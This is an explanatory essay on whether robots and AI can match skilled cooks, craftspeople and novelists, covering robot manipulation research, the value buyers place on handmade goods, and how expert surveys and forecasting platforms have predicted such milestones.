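Whether a robot cooks better than people depends partly on whether customers want a dependable meal or an outstanding one. Suppose diners rate dishes out of 10, and the ratings for each cook's dishes follow a bell curve. An excellent chef averages 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, an ordinary cook averages 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a robot averages 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

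| | Dishes below 6 | Dishes above 8.5 | How often the robot's dish is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent chef | 0.6% | 27% | 12% |
| Ordinary cook | 34% | 5% | 66% |
| Robot | 0.04% | Almost none | |

With these invented numbers, a school canteen should replace its ordinary cook with the robot, because a third of the cook's dishes are disappointing and almost none of the robot's are. Someone booking a table for an anniversary should still choose the excellent chef, because the robot's food is consistently a point worse.

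Consistency could eventually let a robot outcook the chef who taught it, even if the robot couldn't judge the food itself. A chef might cook a dish 30 times and find that one version is clearly the best. A robot that had recorded the temperatures and timings could repeat that version every night, while the chef might struggle to do it again. But this would work only if that version was best because of how the chef cooked it. If it was best because the chef had an especially good fish that day, the recording would be of little use with the next fish.

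## Can AI match skilled hands in craft?

Wood varies from plank to plank, so a cabinetmaker, like a cook, has to keep adjusting to the material. Machines have long been more precise than human hands, but by late 2026 the robots that could adjust to changing material were reliable mainly at simple jobs such as folding towels. There was no good evidence that any of them matched a skilled craftsperson.

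### Risk and certainty

David Pye, in *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968), distinguished two ways of making things. In the *workmanship of risk*, such as whittling a wooden spoon, the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care throughout, so the maker can spoil the work at any moment. In the *workmanship of certainty*, such as moulding a plastic spoon, the tool or machine fixes the result before the work begins.

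Many jobs mix the two. A joiner takes a risk at every stroke when sawing a dovetail by eye, but not when running a router along a metal template. The teaching page *contemporary craft*, which is about Pye's book, points out that making the template often takes workmanship of risk. Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *Craftsmanship* quotes Pye as saying that makers have occasionally used the workmanship of certainty since the Middle Ages.

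Machines have long matched skilled hands in precision. A computer-controlled router can cut a hundred nearly identical dovetails, which few joiners could do. But given a warped board, it will cut the joint where a flat board would have been. A joiner notices the warp and the knot near one end, turns the board over, and moves the joint. Judging an irregular piece of wood, clay or cloth is a separate skill, which AI would have to supply.

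### Can a machine learn what people can't explain?

The classic reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle can't say how they stay upright, and a baker can feel when dough is ready but can't describe the feeling. If a programmer has to write down every step, skills like these seem out of reach for machines.

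The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, a mathematician and a philosopher at Berkeley, took this further in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and later in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The book describes five stages of skill, which could look like this in a joiner:

1. **Novice:** follows fixed rules, such as sawing on the waste side of the line.
2. **Advanced beginner:** also notices things that the rules leave out, such as the saw starting to bind in damp wood.
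3. **Competent:** makes a plan, decides which details matter for it, and feels responsible for the result.
4. **Proficient:** sees at once that a board is likely to split, but still has to think about what to do.
5. **Expert:** changes the angle of the saw without stopping to think.

On this account, beginners rely on rules, and experts have mostly stopped using them. A program built from the rules an expert gives in an interview would therefore be competent at best. This was a good argument against the AI of the 1980s, much of which consisted of such rules.

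The argument is much weaker against models that learn from examples, as AlphaGo did. A robot's neural network doesn't need a description of ready dough if it can learn from enough cases of ready and unready dough. The Dreyfus brothers said an expert responds to a situation because it resembles thousands of earlier ones, which comes close to describing such a network.

But the training examples have to exist first. People had filled the internet with text long before anyone wanted to train a model on it, whereas hardly anyone had a reason to record how hard a carver presses on a chisel. Open X-Embodiment, one of the larger shared collections, has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). That is tiny beside a language model's training data, and the data is harder to combine because the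 robots differ. For example, some have touch sensors in their fingers, while others rely mainly on cameras.

Companies are now paying to fill the gap. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the robot maker Figure decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a new collection of first-person recordings, includes craft work such as sawing planks, marking out boards and whittling sticks, and it classes the sawing and carving as hard.

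Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it pushes, which matters a lot in woodwork. According to *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (2021), a robot can wipe dust off a surface by following its shape, but engraving and planing require such precision that the robot probably has to control the force directly. Without force feedback, the tool can lose contact with the wood without the robot detecting it.

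Cameras can replace touch to some extent. The company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot turning a key in a lock without force sensors, though about five times more slowly than a person. It is unclear how well this would work with a hand plane, where a slight change in pressure can tear the wood instead of taking a clean shaving.

### How robots learn to handle things

Most robots for this kind of work first learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while a program records the camera images and the movements. A neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

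Robots can need many demonstrations to learn to handle soft materials. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on folding a pair of shorts. After training on 100 demonstrations, none of them succeeded once in 50 trials. With 200 demonstrations, the best model succeeded 52% of the time, and the other three still never did.

Developers can reduce the need for demonstrations by starting from a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It has already learned from many pictures, texts and robot recordings, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch what a sleeve looks like. In *ALOE* (2026), the instruction is "Fold the t-shirt", and the model outputs a series of steps, each with 14 numbers that control two arms. It plans 50 steps ahead but carries out only five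 before planning again, so it can react if the cloth slips.

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because a good demonstrator makes few. One remedy is to let the robot try, have a person take over whenever it goes wrong, and add the corrections to the training data. *DeMaVLA* (2026) combined this with a large pretrained model and 37 hours of recorded folding, of which only three involved towels. The robot folded a towel within five minutes in every trial, while a strong existing model did so in 55% of trials.

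A robot can also practise by reinforcement learning, but then somebody has to define success. ALOE penalised the robot for grasping at nothing, picking up several layers at once, or starting to fold before the shirt was flat. The robot avoided the penalty if the clothes ended up "neatly folded", which is a fuzzy criterion. Other researchers chose tests that are easier to apply. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) counts a towel as folded if more than half of it has been turned over onto itself, which is a lenient standard. *π*0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, was stricter in one experiment and required a T-shirt to be folded correctly, with the collar facing up, within 200 seconds.

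Practice also takes up people's time. In ALOE, a person had to mess up the laundry again after each attempt, whereas a chess program can reset the board without human help.

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a way to get more out of each attempt by training a network to predict both the robot's next movement and whether the attempt will succeed, much as AlphaZero's network estimates who will win a game. The program uses the estimate of success to choose between possible movements and to notice failures early. Working alone, Larchenko came first of 62 teams in the simulated round of a 2026 clothes-folding contest and second in the final with real robots. He calls his report an engineering case study, and it doesn't show which parts of the system were responsible for these results.

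His result suggests that simulated cloth is now realistic enough to be useful for training. Clay is harder to simulate because every touch changes both its shape and the way it responds to the next touch, as *Single-View RGB-D Force–Deformation Estimation for Robotic Manipulation of Elasto-Plastic Materials* (2026) explains. A table tennis ball, by contrast, behaves much the same after a thousand hits. Clay's response also depends on its condition. *Visual Sculpting* (2026), a project on robots that sculpt clay, found that planning from the clay's appearance was very sensitive to differences between the simulation and the real material.

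### What robots could do by late 2026

*Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a claim by the French company Gobano Robotics that its robot folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. The robot worked at 68% of a person's pace, so in 18 hours it folds about as many towels as a person would in 12. It can therefore fold more in a day than one person on an ordinary shift.

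Most of the other figures below come from Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026. Many of these figures originally came from the companies that make the robots.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Towels (Gobano) | 99.5% | 68% |
| Napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | About 60% |
| T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | About a fifth on simple items |
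| Jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | A tenth or less |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | About a fifth |
| Plugging in four types of rigid connector | 100% | Slow, at 27 seconds each |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | No robot has done the whole job | |

Robots have quickly become better at folding laundry. A 2022 robot called SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with 93% success, while earlier robots had managed three to six, according to Michigan Public (2022). DYNA's newer model folds about 40 shirts an hour, so the gains since then seem to be more in reliability and endurance than in speed. DYNA's machines have also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months.

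Homes are less orderly than laundries, but the company Sunday reports that in its own tests, its robot folded clothes with 99% success in homes that were new to the robot. The clothes included baby clothes and inside-out trousers. Sunday trained the robot partly on recordings from gloves worn by people handling objects, according to humanoid.guide. Still, in October 2026 no robot could reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing, according to The Conversation.

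For work closer to traditional craft, most of the evidence comes from demonstrations. AgritechTomorrow's *TARS Demonstrates a Robot That Can Perform Hand Embroidery* (2025) describes a live event in December 2025 at which a TARS Robotics humanoid robot threaded a needle and stitched a logo. In October 2026, another Chinese company, Agilink, released a video of a robot hand that had learned from Fu Xianghong, a master of Suzhou silk embroidery. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the hand can split a silk strand, thread a needle, stretch the fabric over a frame and stitch.

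Both companies staged these demonstrations to promote their products. The demonstrations show that the movements are possible, but they don't show how often the robot drops the needle or how its stitches compare with Fu's.

Robots are further behind with furniture. The closest thing to flat-pack assembly that Epoch AI found was a Berkeley robot that handles only one type of plank, holding it in position while a person drives all the screws. In *A Learning Approach to Robot-Agnostic Force-Guided High Precision Assembly* (2020), a program learned to fit two notched timbers together, but in simulation and with a tolerance of 2 millimetres. A gap that size would ruin the look of a dovetailed drawer. In the kitchen, people still cut food faster than the robot in *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026), which had to work within limits on its force and speed.

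A high success rate at folding also means less than it would in joinery, because a robot can pick up a badly folded towel and start again. Gobano's founder says that his robots sometimes fail "but eventually get there". A joiner who saws on the wrong side of the line has lost the board. Suppose a chest of drawers takes 100 careful operations, and a robot gets each one right 99.5% of the time but can't repair its mistakes. It will finish a chest without an error with probability

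0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so it will spoil about four chests in ten. Human joiners make mistakes as well, but much of their skill lies in hiding or repairing them, for instance by gluing a sliver of wood into a gap.

According to Epoch AI, the main obstacle to wider use of robots is the difficulty of *transfer*, which means coping with new objects and places without much retraining. This is a particular problem for craft, because customers often want something different from the last piece the craftsperson made.

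### Throwing a bowl

Pottery shows how these problems combine. In *RoPotter*, Yoo, Hung and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University put a robot arm with one stiff finger next to a pottery wheel turning about three times a second. A person steered the finger with a game controller to make 40 wide bowls and 40 tall ones. The wide bowls were supposed to be 100 millimetres across and 60 high.

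Two depth cameras measured the clay as it turned. The finger hid part of the clay from the cameras, so in one version of the system a program estimated the hidden part from the finger's position and the way clay usually deforms. Because a bowl on a wheel is round, the researchers could simplify the problem by describing the whole shape with the outline of a slice through the middle. A neural network learned to predict the next eight movements from the current shape.

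Yoo and colleagues then had to decide what counted as a good bowl. A collapsed bowl is an obvious failure, but for the others they would have had to choose arbitrarily which flaws were disqualifying. They measured instead how close each bowl was to the demonstrated ones. If *P* and *Q* are sets of points on the surfaces of two bowls, the distance from *P* to *Q* is

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = (1/*N*) Σ min |*p* − *q*|

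where the sum runs over the *N* points *p* in *P*, and the minimum picks the nearest point *q* in *Q*. The researchers averaged the distances in both directions.

With 250 grams of clay, wide bowls made by an existing method differed from the demonstrated ones by an average of 4.95 millimetres, compared with 2.75 for the version that estimated the hidden clay. With more clay, both methods came within about 2.6 millimetres. The demonstrated bowls varied by around 2 millimetres, so neither method had much room to improve by this measure. The new methods adjusted better to the amount of clay, but all the methods tended to make the bowl too tall with extra clay and too short with less, which a potter would correct without much thought.

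The measure also gives too little weight to some serious flaws. A chip in the rim that moved 1% of the points by 10 millimetres would add only about 0.1 millimetres to the average, but few people would buy the bowl. And the measure can't detect superhuman pottery, because a bowl that was better than the demonstrations would score worse than a faithful copy.

A fuller test would have to cover more than the shape:

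| Quality of the bowl | How to check it | When the result is known | Crisp or fuzzy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and width | Ruler or camera | At once | Crisp |
| Even walls | Cut it in half, or scan it | At once | Crisp |
| Survives drying and firing | Look for cracks | Days or weeks later | Crisp but slow |
| Comfortable to hold and drink from | Ask people to use it | After firing | Fuzzy |
| Graceful shape | Ask potters or buyers | At once, but they may disagree | Fuzzy |

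A robot could make 96 practice bowls a day if it worked for 16 hours and each bowl took ten minutes, including cleaning the wheel and putting on a fresh lump of clay. heise online reports that DYNA's folding robots run for up to 16 hours a day in regular use. The bowls would take about 29 kilograms of clay a day, most of which the robot could reuse if nobody fired them. A hundred such robots could make a million bowls in about 104 days, but they would need 12 and a half years to match the number of practice games of chess that AlphaZero played.

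A million attempts might well be enough for a robot to learn to make bowls with even walls, because it would start from human demonstrations and a scanner could score each bowl immediately. But factories already press clay bowls that are more uniform than any potter's. A robot potter would be worth having for what a press can't do, such as adjusting to a wetter batch of clay or making a bowl to suit one customer's hands. It would also need people's opinions to learn to make bowls comfortable and graceful, but ten people each comparing 50 pairs could cover only 1,000 bowls a day, about a tenth of what the hundred robots made.

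### What buyers pay for in handmade things

Even a perfect bowl made by a robot might sell for less than a potter's. *The Handmade Effect*, a 2015 series of studies by the marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer, found that people thought a product more attractive when told it was handmade rather than machine-made. This seemed to be partly because they felt that handmade things contain love. People were more inclined to buy handmade gifts for someone they loved, but not for people they were less close to.

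Watches are a similar case. A cheap quartz watch keeps better time than a mechanical one that costs thousands of dollars, yet many people still want the mechanical one. Machines surpassed watchmakers at accuracy decades ago, and the best watchmakers kept their customers by selling qualities other than accuracy.

Makers agree that handwork is worth more. Rowden's *The Art of Workmanship*, from a furniture workshop that teaches the craft, says that Pye's book helps explain why handmade furniture is worth far more than machine-made products. The workshop has an interest in this view, but so do the customers who share it, since they have paid for handmade furniture.

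The meaning of "handmade" is less clear. Pye titled one of his chapters "Is anything done by hand?", and a potter's wheel and a joiner's saw are both machines of a sort. Buyers may be paying for a person's attention more than for the use of hands. If so, a robot that carves each spoon differently to suit the grain would be doing the workmanship of risk but not making what these buyers want.

Suppose a potter and a robot each make a bowl. Customers who don't know which is which would pay $40 for either, but they would pay $60 for the potter's if they knew. The extra $20 is for who made the bowl, so the robot can't close that gap by getting better at pottery. It can only make a bowl that is worth more in other ways or costs less. A robot might surpass potters by every test of the bowl itself, and customers might still prefer the potter's. Similarly, some readers think less of a story when it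 is labeled as AI-written.

Plenty of skilled handwork earns no such premium, though, such as fitting a kitchen worktop against a crooked wall or replacing a broken rung in an old chair, a repair that can cost more than a new chair. These jobs need judgement about irregular material, and the results are easy to check by looking for a gap between the worktop and the wall or testing whether the chair wobbles.

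## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts done?

In 2016, AI researchers expected a machine to be able to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022 and write a best-selling novel by about 2049. The laundry forecast was too early. By 2023, researchers expected the novel around 2030 instead.

### What the surveys asked

These dates come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 352 replies. It covered 32 tasks, but each person saw only a few, so the date for the novel is based on 27 answers and the date for laundry on 30.

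The team repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). By 2023, each task had about 250 answers. In July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace said results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", but they don't seem to have appeared.

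In every round, researchers estimated when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Half of them gave the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of it happening within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

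A date calculated from combined forecasts can hide strong disagreement. If half the researchers were sure that AI would write a best-seller by 2030, and the other half were sure it wouldn't before 2060, their average probability would reach 50% in 2030, a date that half of them considered impossible.

The table shows these combined dates for 2016 and 2023. It also shows the 2016 and 2022 median answers of the people who gave years, which the blogger Scott Alexander lists in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The two methods give somewhat different dates, so it is safest to compare only dates produced by the same method.

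| Task | Combined, 2016 | Combined, 2023 | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2022 | By 2033 | 2021–22 | 2027 |
| Fake a new song by a particular artist | 2027 | By 2028 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | By 2033 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | About 2030 | 2046 | 2032 |
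| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2045 | 2066 | 2037 |

### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date for laundry slipped by more than five years, so in 2022 researchers still thought it was about five years away. The typical task's date slipped by three years over the same period. Alexander suggests that many researchers gave a length of time that sounded reasonable for the task's difficulty, and would have given much the same answer in any year.

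By contrast, the expected wait for an AI-written novel more than halved between 2022 and 2023 alone, according to AI Impacts. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, which may well explain the change. Researchers' expectations about laundry, which depends on robots, hardly changed in that year, and ChatGPT's release was little reason to revise them.

The surveyed researchers also forecast when AI would do everything better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 their combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks, but 2116 for all occupations. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the wording of the question seems to have had a very large effect. When researchers named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematical jobs 91 times, and jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media 39 times. They may have chosen computing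 more often because people see the difficulties of their own work most clearly.

### How accurate were the early forecasts?

In March 2023, Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, counted how many of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved. He found 10, while the researchers' answers implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

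(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the researchers gave and *o* is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19.

That score is decent but not impressive, since somebody who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. So the researchers judged the overall pace well but had only a modest idea of which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score look slightly worse than it should. He found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

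The 2022 researchers did much worse. By the time Alexander checked their forecasts in 2023, AI had achieved nine tasks, all earlier than the median forecast, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had been achieved before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for poker was 2027.

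A panel of judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the 2022 survey, had achieved five more of the tasks. Researchers had expected the three with fairly clear standards of success, such as answering simple factual questions, to take four or five years, and the two fuzzy ones to take nine or ten. So the forecasts were further off on the fuzzy tasks, although judges can be more lenient when a task has no clear standard.

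This is how the tasks most relevant to fuzzy standards and skilled work have turned out, along with one from mathematics for comparison:

| Task | Expected date | Outcome | How it was decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2032 (2022 survey) | Met in 2022 | Judges' opinion of ChatGPT |
| Explain a program's game moves so that a layperson is satisfied | 2031 (2022 survey) | Met in 2022 | Judges' opinion of ChatGPT |
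| Write a school history essay that would get high grades | 2023 (2016 survey) | Met in 2023 | Alexander's own assessment |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2021–22 (2016 survey) | Missed | No robot had publicly done it by 2023 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 survey) | Met in 2026 | Published proofs |

The mathematics forecast was off by the most. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem such as one of the seven with a million-dollar prize (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint), but it took about three. The result may not strictly count, because the question required the AI to work without further human input, and it is unclear how much help people gave.

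The same researchers thought that AI would write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem. They may have underestimated how much it helps when a computer can check the answer. But nobody can be certain they got the order wrong, because it is much harder to tell whether AI could write such a novel yet.

### Why the wording made scoring hard

The survey asked about a novel or short story "good enough to make it" onto the *New York Times* best-seller list, and a laboratory only had to be able to produce one. An AI novel on the list would settle the question, and anyone could check that. Until one appears, we can't tell whether AI is unable to write such a book or whether no publisher has promoted one.

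The laundry task has the opposite problem. A stopwatch can show whether a robot folds "as fast" as the median clothing store employee, but somebody has to decide how neat a pile must be to count as folded "as well". The robots described in the section on craft were all slower than people, so for now speed alone is enough to show that they fall short. Once a robot is fast enough, people may start to disagree about whether it folds neatly enough.

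People have already had this kind of disagreement about school essays. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave an essay by GPT-3.5 "a 5 - maybe a 6" and concluded that this was not quite a high mark. Levermore replied that he thought the newer GPT-4 met the standard, though he hadn't looked into it in depth. A more generous marker could have dated this milestone several months earlier with the same technology.

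Even a careful writer can judge the same milestone inconsistently. One of Alexander's tables lists human-level speech transcription as achieved, while another lists it as not yet achieved.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Levermore notes that among researchers surveyed in 2016, those who answered with a year typically gave AI a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song within 10 years, while those who answered with a probability typically put that chance at 27.5%. These answers should have matched, so many of the researchers probably had no settled view.

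### Turning a fuzzy outcome into a question

Forecasting platforms need questions that people can later settle without dispute. They can replace a fuzzy outcome with something easy to look up, such as a price, a prize or a place in the charts. They can also describe a test in advance or let a panel vote.

Suppose a forecaster wants to ask whether a robot will make better soup than the best chefs by 2030. A version that can be settled might be: "By the end of 2030, will a robot's soup win more than half of the comparisons in a published blind tasting with at least 200 diners, against soups by three chefs whose restaurants have a Michelin star?" This specifies the judges, the rivals and the winning margin, but the answer will be no if nobody holds the tasting. If there is a 60% chance that a robot could win by then, and a 25% chance that somebody would hold the tasting if it could, the chance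 of a yes is only

0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

The forecasters who gave 15% mostly doubted that anyone would organise the tasting, but a reader might think they doubted the robot's ability. Grace and her colleagues avoided this problem by asking what was feasible, but that made their questions harder to settle. Forecasters usually have to accept one problem or the other.

| What we want to know | A question that can be settled | What is lost |
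|---|---|---|
| Can AI write an excellent novel? | Will an AI novel reach a best-seller list? | Sales also reflect fame, advertising and readers' feelings about AI |
| Can a robot cook better than top chefs? | Will one win a specified blind tasting? | The answer is no if nobody holds the tasting |
| Are household robots useful? | Will one cost less than $20,000? | A cheap robot may be useless |
| Is AI as good as professionals? | Will most of a panel say so? | The forecast is about the panel's opinion |

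A forecast of how experts will vote is easy to misread as the probability of an event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists and others every month. One question described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the question had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest to reality, and the organisers later corrected the wording.

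The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose the rapid scenario doesn't show how likely the expert thinks it is to win a majority. A forecast of 23% could come from an expert who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose it, and so sees no chance of a majority, or from one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The scenario also includes both novels and cancer cures, so the answers are weak evidence of what experts expect of fiction. And because a novel can be "worthy" of a Pulitzer without winning one, the vote doesn't remove the fuzziness it was supposed to.

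### Current panels and platforms

The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as an AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. That includes the work of novelists and graphic designers but not of cooks and joiners. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, expect it in 2047.

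These experts may be too cautious. They also predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. But software is easier to check than fiction, so faster progress in software may not mean faster progress in writing.

Forecasts for household robots vary with the question. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Metaculus forecasters were less optimistic about how useful such robots would be. In October 2025 they expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032, according to the page for Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). The main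 question on that page is about a robot that can change a baby's nappy safely and unassisted, which forecasters expected in 2041. Only 18 people had answered the nappy question, and 53 had answered the one about a reliable household robot.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites two other forecasts about housework. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, thinks a humanoid that can do household chores is about a decade away. An expert panel surveyed in 2020 and 2021 expected that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years. It is hard to say what would prove the panel's forecast right, especially since many homes already have a dishwasher.

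### Soon, much later, or no answer

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write best-selling fiction by about 2030, and Edwin Chen of Surge expects models to have taste very soon. The main reason to expect this is that developers can usually improve whatever they can score, and they can use people's choices to score even taste.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a long lag, because he thinks making something work at scale is far harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers. He describes a driverless taxi that left him in the wrong place, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. His argument is mainly about how soon AI will change the economy rather than when it will first surpass humans, since a single robot could outcook every chef long before most restaurants could buy one.

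Others deny the question has an answer, because they think a feeling about a novel or a soup can't be true or false. But they can still forecast how people will respond. If 70 of 100 diners choose the robot's soup in a blind tasting, a forecaster who predicted 40 was wrong, whether or not one soup was really better.
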